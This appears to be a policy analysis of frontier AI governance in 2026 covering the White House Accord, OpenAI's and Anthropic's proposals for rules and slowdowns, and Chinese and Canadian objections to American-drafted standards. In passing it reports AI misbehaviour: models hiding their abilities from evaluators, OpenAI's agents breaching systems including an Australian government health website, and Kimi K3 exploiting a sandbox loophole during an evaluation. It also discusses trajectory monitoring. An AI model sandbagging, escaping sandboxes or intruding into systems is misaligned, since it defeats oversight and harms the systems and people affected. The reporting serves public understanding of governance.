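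The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a shorter reach but firmer dates. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The promises of monitoring, outside audits and board review had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the signatories. The White House then announced the following deadlines, according to CNA:

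- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor model safety. It also announces how it will introduce internal controls, including some to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent committee of the board meet by then to review compliance.

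Each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor would check. The auditor could help write them in January, but would then be judging its own work. Because the standards are internal to each company, all six companies could receive clean reports despite taking different levels of care.

Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company that misses a date faces no penalty. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Her question is the right one, although her company sells such audits and she therefore has an interest in strict rules about who may offer them. SAFA would certify auditors itself, so the companies under audit would control the body that approves their auditors. OpenAI has also endorsed a California bill, AB 1405, that would make AI auditors register with the state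 and meet rules on independence and transparency, whereas under the Accord's published deadlines a company simply hires an auditor.

All six signatories are American. The Accord places no duty on a Chinese or European developer and offers it no way of taking part.

### OpenAI's changing plan for an American-led body

OpenAI has changed its proposal for setting standards through governments several times in 2026. The main versions differ in what the United States would lead and whether China would be a member.

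| 2026 | What OpenAI proposed | How other countries come in | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | An American-led body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | As members | Reportedly a member |
| July | An American-led forum that sets accepted standards and analyses risks | Those that take part and follow the rules get access to the technology | Not named |
| 9 September | Compatible international standards, after credible ones at home | By developing similar approaches | Not named |
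| 21 September | Technical standards, with CAISI working alongside the safety institutes of ten other countries | Each government decides whether to adopt them | Not among the ten |
| 30 November | Shared limits and thresholds for all frontier labs | No role for governments | Not named |

The reported May idea and the July forum take nearly opposite approaches to membership. The IAEA sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and its members include the United States, Russia and China. A body of that kind needs the countries with the most dangerous technology as members. By July OpenAI was choosing partners by their political systems. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) described a global approach "built on democratic values" and giving "the good guys" the tools to defend themselves, terms on which China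 could hardly qualify.

Lehane also quoted Altman's proposal for a forum, published in the Financial Times after heads of leading labs discussed the matter at a G7 meeting, which Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea also attended. The forum would make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". This is a serious incentive for Kenya, which has no frontier lab, but a weak one for Moonshot or DeepSeek, which train their own models and give the parameters away. Altman's wording did not formally exclude Chinese companies, but it offered them something they mostly don't need in return for following rules they would have had little part in writing.

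The domestic half of the plan has changed much less. In June OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed CAISI as the federal government's main institution for frontier safety. In July Lehane called for independent audits of the companies. He also accepted that laws from California, New York and Illinois could supply a common baseline for Congress to adopt later, a process OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Under this plan, legislators would vote on the rules, CAISI would test the models, and auditors would check the rest. The September proposal would extend this arrangement abroad through CAISI's counterparts.

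Lehane (2026) argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the United States must have credible standards at home before it can lead internationally. He would limit the strictest requirements to the few well-resourced labs that build the most capable systems. He also warned against using frontier safety as a disguised policy on open-weight models, most of which he said compete on cost, control and speed of response. His approach would spare most Chinese open-weight models for now, but a Chinese lab that later reached the frontier would come under rules that others had already settled.

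OpenAI's September standards would bind nobody until a government adopted them, and Australia's plans show one way that could happen. On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the plan, mentions independent evaluation, rapid incident reports, a new regulator and "significant penalties". The government has not published a draft law or said which models would count. If it took the missing definitions from an American-led standard, DeepSeek and OpenAI would both have to meet a standard that OpenAI had helped to write.

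### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has proposed a different plan in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restates the three steps from his 12 September essay. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, independent testers with access like an employee's. Democratic governments and industry would then jointly govern the pace of AI. Finally, the United States would seek coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

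Amodei leaves China out of the group that would first decide how fast AI should advance and brings it in only at the last step, as the other party to a negotiation. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He therefore argues that the United States should slow down without losing its lead.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports the argument of Anthropic's head that tighter export controls would preserve the American lead and so give companies time to develop their models more carefully. With a hypothetical nine-month lead, American labs could work on safeguards for six months and still be ahead, whereas if they were level with Chinese labs, any delay would put them behind. Trump has instead used the risk of China catching up to argue for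 lighter rules.

A lead gives a company time to be cautious, but the company could instead use nine spare months to get twelve months ahead. Anthropic has used at least some of its time for caution. It delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety-related work and that more than 100 others will follow. These are the company's own statements, but postponing a training run costs money, and outsiders would eventually notice if the next model arrived on the old schedule.

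The plan is less likely to persuade the Chinese government. Amodei is asking it to cooperate on slowing down while asking the US government to keep China behind. A Chinese official could agree fully with him about the risk of losing control of AI and still suspect that the slowdown would benefit Anthropic more than DeepSeek.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay, dated 30 November, proposes a federal law built on five principles. InfoCom and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* give the details:

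- **Risk assessment:** developers assess the dangers of a model before they release it, and also when they train it or use it internally.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies or licensed third parties run mandatory tests, and the government can block a model it judges unsafe.
- **Embedded evaluators:** independent testers work inside the companies.
- **Speed limits:** a developer may have to wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a powerful new model to build better ones.
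- **Pacing:** the government can stop a training run or a deployment if capabilities pass set limits while safeguards lag behind.

Under Amodei's proposal, Congress would vote on the rules, and the companies being tested would no longer decide whether they had passed. This goes well beyond the disclosure duties in the state laws. States could pass stricter rules, and a company that complied would still be liable if its model harmed someone.

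The waiting period is the most novel of the five. At present a lab can use a new model to help build its successor as soon as training ends. Under Amodei's rule, testers would first have two or three months to look for problems in the new model. Suppose a lab takes 120 days to build each generation with help from the last. If all work stopped during a 90-day wait, each generation would take 210 days. In practice the staff would keep working with the older model, so the delay would be shorter, and barely noticeable if the new model was only slightly better at research. The rule would slow a lab most when its models were speeding up research most, which is when Amodei thinks a slowdown matters.

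Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days, rather than 60, on its own. Presumably, that is as long as it thinks it can wait while competitors don't wait at all. Amodei welcomed the White House Accord, but similarly argued that a single company backing out of its voluntary promises would be enough to endanger the public.

An American law could reach a Chinese developer that sold its services in the United States, but it could not delay a training run in Hangzhou. Three of the five principles concern what happens inside a lab before release, so they would bind American developers but not Chinese ones unless Beijing passed something similar. The coordination with China that Amodei wants would have to fill that gap, and American legislators have less control over it than over any other part of his plan.

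*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders have joined calls for a bill, although the White House may well resist. Some Democrats want more than Amodei does. Representative Greg Casar wrote in a social media post quoted by Common Dreams that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so.

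Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay. It proposes two principles. The first is to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with limits that could rise over time. The second is that a lab must demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going past each capability threshold. The main criterion at the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

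Altman and Brockman do not mention legislation or a role for the US government, as Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* notes. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* adds that they propose no mechanism to enforce the limits. OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules in September, so the omission may not mean its policy has changed. But an agreement among the labs to cap capabilities is the kind of deal that would attract antitrust scrutiny.

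OpenAI and Anthropic both cite their pauses as proof that they are serious. OpenAI says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Webtekno points out that this pause followed a series of security breaches by OpenAI's agents, whereas Amodei said no incident prompted Anthropic's delay.

### What an embedded evaluator can see

An outside tester usually gets a nearly finished model for a limited time and sees only what the lab chooses to show. In a post on X that ETV Bharat reproduced, Amodei promised third-party evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", and Anthropic has since begun working with some. An evaluator with that access could follow a model through training, read how staff discussed an alarming result, and notice if managers cut a test short to meet a release date. TC260, the Chinese standards committee, worries about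 models that hide their abilities from evaluators. Such a model might pass a two-week examination but reveal those abilities over months of ordinary use inside the company.

Article 19 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI services lets the authorities inspect a service and obliges its provider to cooperate. The provider must explain the source, amount and type of its training data, how workers labelled it, and how the algorithm works. It must also give the inspectors technical help and data. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, the authorities can order it to suspend the service. DeepSeek cannot legally refuse these inspections, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and could end their access, with some damage to its reputation.

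In other ways, the Chinese inspector has the weaker position. The measures don't cover models that a company uses only internally, and even TC260's framework doesn't provide for anyone to stay on site. An evaluator embedded at Anthropic can probably see more, and sooner, than an inspector from the Cyberspace Administration, but has no power to stop anything. The text of the measures doesn't show how closely Chinese inspectors look in practice.

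Amodei's proposed law would let the government block a model based on what testers found, combining the evaluator's access with the regulator's power. Anthropic's current arrangement does not combine the two, and its credibility depends heavily on what evaluators may publish without the company's permission. An evaluator who could see everything but needed approval to publish would reassure Anthropic's managers more than its competitors.

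### The case for drafting first

The labs give several reasons for not waiting for someone else to write the rules. One is that they have technical knowledge that officials may lack, for example about monitoring AI agents. Lehane's September post called monitoring the most urgent subject for an industry standard. For its Astra model, OpenAI had begun to monitor full trajectories, the complete record of an agent's steps including its written reasoning, and required an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. An official who has never run such a system might ask only for a log of its final outputs, and so miss an agent that considered breaking the rules but decided against it.

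ETV Bharat reports that industry insiders also doubt CAISI has the expertise and money to examine the newest models properly. That seems plausible, but it is as much an argument for funding CAISI as for replacing it. Hassabis expects industry to pay most of the cost of his proposed body, which would need first-rate staff and a great deal of computing power. The companies could instead pay that money to the government as a levy, which would give them less influence over how it was spent.

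Speed is the labs' more persuasive reason. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared legislators to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. It said that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), Altman said in September that OpenAI would slow AI down without waiting for Congress, which was unlikely to pass anything before the end of the year. But private drafting has not been very quick either. SAFA had not visibly launched ten weeks after the first reports about it, and the first deadline under the Accord falls three months after the signing.

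OpenAI adds a reason that concerns other labs rather than governments. Altman and Brockman wrote that they increasingly make consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. A lab that pauses alone falls behind its rivals without learning whether they would have paused too. A common rule would help even if its first version was mediocre, provided that the lab's rivals, which for OpenAI now include Chinese companies, had signed up to it.

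The claim that no other body is ready to act is true of the US federal government, where the draft executive order stalled and Congress has passed nothing, but it is not true more widely. Stan reports that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September, two days before the news about SAFA. Chinese authorities are drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents. Australia announced its plan the same day it released the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents got into a government health website. The Australian government called the incident unacceptable and considered OpenAI's disclosure of it inadequate.

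## Chinese objections to rules drafted by American labs

Some Chinese critics of these plans object that competitors are writing the rules before China can take part, and others that those competitors would profit from the rules. Officials and state media also accuse the Americans of trying to hold China back, while several scientists think the plans restrict too much. Few of the critics oppose safety rules as such. Most of them were responding to Amodei's essays on pacing, so their arguments apply less directly to SAFA and OpenAI's proposed standards.

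### Ministries, advisers and companies

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. He warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. He added that all parties should promote open and inclusive development together. He didn't accuse Anthropic of protecting its profits or say who should write safety standards.

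The commerce ministry was harsher, describing the essay as more evidence that Washington seeks "technological hegemony". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, takes the remarks from the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, and points out that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown that same Monday, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian report based on the Washington Post.

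The Insider also presents an article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, as a reaction to Amodei. Chen wrote that some countries use the language of national security to restrict other countries' access to advanced technology. The quoted passage does not mention any company, and Chen had probably finished the article before Amodei's essay appeared, since it came out in a magazine the same weekend. The article is better evidence of the government's settled view of American chip controls than of its view of pacing.

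State media made most of the claims about motive. In an editorial quoted by Tom's Hardware, China Daily alleged that the American executives wanted to hold back China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. The Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The Global Times' longer reports rely on named academics and analysts, who may well believe what they said, but the paper chose whom to interview and which remarks to print.

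At a December forum in Hong Kong, two scientists who advise the Chinese government rejected calls from Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down AI development, according to Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which cites a South China Morning Post report. Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, and Gong Ke heads an institute that studies China's AI development strategy. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore organised the forum. Neither scientist was announcing government policy, and their reported remarks concern the pace of AI more than who writes the standards.

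The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax do not appear to have published company positions on the American plans, although a statement in Chinese could easily have gone unnoticed abroad. The closest thing is a remark by one engineer who worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models. He rejected pacing because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, which cites Nikkei Asia. He did not mention hegemony or the Cold War in that remark.

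Senior people at these companies do speak publicly about other subjects. At a Beijing conference in January, leaders and researchers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent discussed chips, open models and the American lead. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translated part of the discussion. Yao Shunyu of Tencent named lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips, as one of China's main bottlenecks. But the conference took place eight months before Amodei's essay, and Yao's remark about chip supply doesn't show what Tencent thinks of an American hacking test.

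### Rules before the invitation

China's government had stated the principle behind the exclusion objection a year before the dispute. In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told a UN meeting that AI governance should give countries equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). The objection's other premise, that Amodei's plan brings China in only at its last step, is a matter of record. If both premises hold, China would join an arrangement after its competitors had settled the main terms. In *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, a column in a Singapore newspaper, Lim (2026) sums up Beijing's demand as an equal seat where standards are set.

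People outside China share the principle. At a conference hosted by China, the UN Secretary-General said that a technology that will shape humanity's future "cannot be governed by a handful of countries, or a handful of companies", according to a United Nations transcript.

The best reply to this objection is that a lab doesn't need anyone's permission to restrict itself. When Anthropic admits embedded evaluators or postpones a training run, it binds only Anthropic, and DeepSeek loses nothing by missing the discussion. The objection is stronger when a rule binds outsiders, as an American standard would if Australia wrote it into law. It is therefore weak against the voluntary pauses and much stronger against SAFA, whose founders would decide which models count as frontier models.

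Amodei could also answer that he does want China to take part. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic argued in an earlier report on pausing AI development that a pause by one lab would achieve little, and proposed that well-resourced labs in several countries stop together under the same verifiable conditions. The analysis infers that this would require both the United States and China. The proposal answers the complaint that Anthropic wants a global agreement without China, but not the complaint that China would have no part in drafting it.

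China's record on this point is also mixed. China Daily has been inconsistent in defending equal drafting, since it was earlier enthusiastic about a Chinese-proposed body that would set standards for Western companies, though the principle may still be sound. The Seoul Commitments, which Zhipu signed alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, might be an example of a more acceptable process, because neither the American nor the Chinese government convened the summit.

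### Safety rules and cheaper rivals

The commercial-motive argument has the most evidence attached to it. In its simplest form, it runs as follows:

1. Chinese open-weight models are close to the best American models and much cheaper.
2. OpenAI and Anthropic need to protect their lead, especially while they are courting investors.
3. A slowdown, or a set of expensive safety rules, would hurt their challengers more than it hurt them.
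4. Their calls for safety are therefore at least partly an attempt to protect their business.

The first premise is well supported. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, estimated in September that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only a little more than four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

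Other figures are in the same range. *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) quotes a manager at Alibaba Cloud who put China only "100 days behind" in frontier models. CAISI's comparison of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, with an OpenAI model from the previous December implies a gap of about six months. These numbers don't measure exactly the same thing, because Mozilla compared open-weight models with closed ones, whoever made them, while the Alibaba manager compared two countries.

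Company estimates of how far China trails also need some care, because Chinese executives may benefit from understating the gap to investors and exaggerating it when they want chips. In January, officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up, and blamed American chip controls. One analyst suggested that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026).

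The price difference is larger than the capability gap. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that a complex workload cost $0.03 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $3.15, or 105 times as much, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’* (2026). The test compared a DeepSeek model known for its low price with Anthropic's flagship at the time, so the difference for work of equal quality is probably smaller. Even a tenth of that difference would worry a company that has to fund its data centres from subscriptions.

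OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to list on the stock market. The Associated Press reported that they could be worth many hundreds of billions of dollars when they do, according to People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a reprint of a Global Times report. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that Anthropic planned to raise $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Amodei published his essay the day after those plans became known. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the essay could help Anthropic present slower revenue growth as responsible leadership.

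Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, offered a broader version of this theory. He told the Global Times that if people believe AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, they come to see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business, which raises its valuation and its influence on policy. Liu still thinks people should take the long-term risks seriously.

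The argument's third premise is weak because it combines two things with opposite effects. A slowdown by the leaders alone helps the challengers. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead. If Chinese developers kept working at their usual speed and the delay carried through to the release, Anthropic would have given up that much of its advantage. A company that cared only about keeping cheaper rivals away would be unwise to accept such a delay.

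Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, told the Global Times that established companies can absorb the cost of tests and third-party audits, while later entrants and smaller companies would struggle. This is generally true, since an audit costs much the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Drafters can reduce the problem by applying the strictest duties only to the largest developers, as California does with its revenue threshold and as Lehane proposed for OpenAI's plan. But Alibaba and Tencent are large too, so an exemption for small companies would not protect all of Anthropic's competitors.

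The Global Times also argued that Anthropic's conduct did not match its words. It listed a $35 billion computing deal with Lambda, a $45 billion agreement with Nscale and a commitment to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. That last criticism was reasonable on 18 September but is now out of date. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models later that month, and Anthropic announced its delay in November. The computing deals are weaker evidence than the tabloid suggests, because Anthropic also needs computers to serve existing customers and test models for safety.

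None of this shows that the two labs are indifferent to money. Six weeks might even be a small sacrifice for the publicity, for a company that hopes to raise $100 billion. Thorbecke reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Anthropic's prospectus also warns investors about "existential" dangers from AI, but companies list risks in a prospectus partly to avoid lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of either sincerity or marketing. The pauses are better evidence, because each company gave up something a rival could use.

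Several Western critics share the suspicion. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the slowdown proposal "a regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the proposal's timing was "very suspicious", coming just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American prices. She still believes the labs have real safety concerns alongside their "commercial anxiety".

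Max von Thun directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He told Tom's Hardware that many people in the industry hold their safety views "very genuinely", but that OpenAI and Anthropic lack strong protection against competitors. He said governments should not let such companies "form a safety cartel". He favours public rules such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents.

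Von Thun's conclusion is stronger than the one in state media because it doesn't depend on knowing Amodei's motives. A company can profit from a true warning, so a commercial motive doesn't refute the risk. TC260's Framework 3.0 names many of the same risks, and its drafters had no financial stake in Anthropic. But the motive is a good reason to keep the labs from setting the thresholds alone, since even honest people with a large financial interest tend to judge their own product safe enough and worry more about a competitor's.

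The same caution applies to the companies that benefit from rejecting the rules. A standard that made open release harder would threaten both Moonshot and DeepSeek. Moonshot has closed a funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion, and DeepSeek is close to raising $12 billion, according to Bloomberg reports cited by NDTV Profit.

### A slowdown that keeps China behind

The main premises of the containment argument come from Amodei himself. In his September essay, he asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He wrote that such measures, if done well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". He also argued that any slowdown by democratic countries should be limited enough to preserve that lead, according to a Reuters report cited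 by Chen (2026) in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American lab is four months ahead of a Chinese rival. The American lab delays its next model by three months for safety reasons, while a chip shortage delays the Chinese lab's by six. Both have slowed down, which is good for anyone worried about the speed of AI development, but the American lead has grown from four months to seven. A Chinese negotiator who looked only at the safety benefit would overlook the proposal's effect on that lead.

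Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by seeking China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. That slightly overstates the problem, because governments often pressure a country while negotiating with it, and Amodei thinks a larger lead would give American labs time to be careful. The more serious problem is that his plan doesn't say when the pressure would end. Under it, the United States would try to hold back even a Chinese lab that passed every safety test.

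Beijing may object most to American labs drafting the rules. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, argued on the Trivium China Podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). He described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing would not put at risk after years of catching up. Some analysts already see the chip controls as a kind of slowdown that the United States imposes on China alone.

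Still, the objection applies more to Amodei's whole package than to a safety standard. American restrictions on advanced chips have affected Chinese companies for years, and they would continue if every lab dropped the idea of pacing. A standard for testing whether a model can hack into a bank works without export controls. One way to check whether a clause is about safety or containment is to ask whether its drafters would keep it if China had as many chips as the United States. They would keep a requirement to test for cyberattacks, but not a rule that lets the government slow a lab only if its foreign rivals stay behind.

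Americans also disagree about whether to slow AI development. Trump and House Republican leaders opposed a slowdown, partly because they feared losing the race to China. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a Global Times report, Qi (2026) quotes experts who say that both American camps want to contain China. The experts have a point, since Amodei and his opponents both want the United States to stay ahead. But an argument that counts slowing down and refusing to slow down as equally good evidence of containment would be hard to disprove. The camps disagree about whether American labs should stop when a model looks dangerous, and China should care about that.

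The objection applies to OpenAI even though its September proposal was about standards. According to Tom's Hardware, the company supports a bipartisan effort in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. OpenAI also left China off its list of partner institutes. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, warned in Chen's report that governance should not become a tool for locking in an existing technological advantage. OpenAI could answer him more convincingly by publishing a clause that would be hard for its own models to meet.

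### Development first

Gao Wen's objection would apply even if the Americans had no commercial or strategic motive. "Development is paramount," he told the Hong Kong forum, and regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. He assumes, in effect, that a general slowdown would sacrifice large benefits and that regulators can identify the dangerous systems without one. The first assumption is close to official policy, since China's latest five-year plan makes the use of AI one of the country's main development strategies.

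The second is doubtful. An engineer can specify the load on a bridge, but nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model will be able to do, so developers find out after training it. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua dean who moderated the session, replied to Gao that the companies building leading models may not know beforehand when one will cross the limits they have set. A regulator that waited for a system to exceed its design would therefore act too late. To apply Gao's rule in time, it would have to test every model near the frontier, probably during training as well as before release.

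That would bring Gao close to the American proposals. Amodei wants developers to assess models during training, and OpenAI wants proof of adequate safeguards before a lab crosses a capability threshold. All three accept some restrictions on AI without calling for a complete halt. They disagree about how many models need special treatment and who must prove what. Gao would let work continue unless a system shows particular dangerous traits, whereas OpenAI's second principle would require the lab to demonstrate its safeguards first.

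Gong Ke added that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI with civil aviation, which has strict safety rules and still innovates, and he called for mandatory incident reports, according to Kanchwala. Lehane used the same comparison, but it supports more regulation than either man seems to want, because market forces don't decide when a new airliner may fly. An airline, like a lab, profits from moving quickly while others bear much of the risk.

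Some Chinese specialists also recognise that waiting for evidence is risky. Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, warned against finding and fixing weaknesses only after a system is finished, according to Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (2026). He said that some models could already carry out attacks autonomously and that waiting for damage could lead to large losses. Premier Li Qiang similarly warned at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian of "serious consequences" if governance failed to keep pace, as The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* reports. Beijing's "development first" position therefore emphasises development but does not reject regulation.

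### Risks that Chinese developers may not have met

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in Shanghai on 17 September that American developers have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are. He said they may perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot. Chinese developers therefore "may need to speed up their pace" until they can feel those risks too, he said, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. He added that China must balance development against risk.

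Xu hedged nearly every sentence, and some of the coverage removed the hedges. Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, notes that the New York Post reported Xu as saying that Chinese researchers must increase their speed. Xu also speaks for a supplier more than for a model lab. Huawei is China's main domestic source of the computers developers need to train advanced models, so it gains when they build faster, although Xu said on the same day that Huawei already could not meet demand.

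His premise is plausible. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the Wall Street Journal that people at American labs may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier. A hacking ability that appears only in the largest models would appear first at American labs. This difference would help explain why Chinese developers sound less alarmed, without assuming they are careless.

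Standards writers don't have to build a dangerous model to learn from one, just as a chemist can learn from an explosion in another laboratory without repeating it. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, did something similar when it drew on industry reports of misbehaving models. If developers sped up to encounter a danger sooner, they would have less time to prepare for it, and nobody would have tested their safeguards on a model that powerful.

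Xu's argument would be stronger if he had said that Chinese developers have to rely on their competitors' accounts of what happens inside the most advanced models. Those competitors want to use the same evidence to set limits for everyone, and a sensible engineer would want to see the test results before accepting them. This is a reason for American labs to share evidence with outsiders, including Chinese ones, before asking anyone to accept a threshold, but it does not give Chinese labs a reason to hurry.

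The two experiences may also be closer than Xu thinks. A DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy", according to Thorbecke. She also reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running tests, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The finding comes from an American company, Frontier Security, and Moonshot might dispute it. But Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so Chinese researchers can try to reproduce the result without first building a more powerful model.

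## Broader international standards and who asks for them

Some companies outside China also complain that a few American labs are writing rules for everyone. Cohere of Canada has made the clearest demand for a wider process. Mistral of France has criticised the American debate but wants something different. Both companies compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for customers, so they have a stake in the outcome. Countries can write a standard together in several ways, and a company like Cohere or Moonshot would have a different amount of influence in each.

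### What the companies want

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, replied to Amodei's first essay a day later in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks who should write them and "whose interests the rules are protecting". He accuses the American labs of wanting a cartel and cites two cases from other industries in support. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three credit-rating firms an official status but published no criteria for a fourth to earn it. The firms were paid by the companies whose bonds they graded. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to subprime mortgage securities. In 1985 European car makers lobbied for an exemption from competition law, arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced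 them.

The first case is uncomfortably similar to SAFA, which would certify the auditors that its own founders pay. But in both cases a public authority granted the privilege, so having governments draft the standards would not be enough to prevent a repeat. The rating firms would have faced more competition if the regulator had published criteria that any qualified newcomer could meet. Gomez's history therefore supports open criteria more than it supports any particular forum.

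He has described the forum he wants in two ways. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he told an investment summit in Toronto in September that AI's risks need a globally coordinated response, with solutions from the public and governments in consultation with industry. In June, after the G7 meeting, Fortune (2026) reported that he said leaders and AI executives there largely agreed that democratic countries should coordinate on standards. A global response would have to include China, which a group of democracies would leave out. The democracies could agree first and talk to Beijing afterwards, but that is the order Chinese critics dislike in Amodei's plan. The June version also had much the same membership as the US-led body that Hassabis proposed at the same meeting, according to Brookings.

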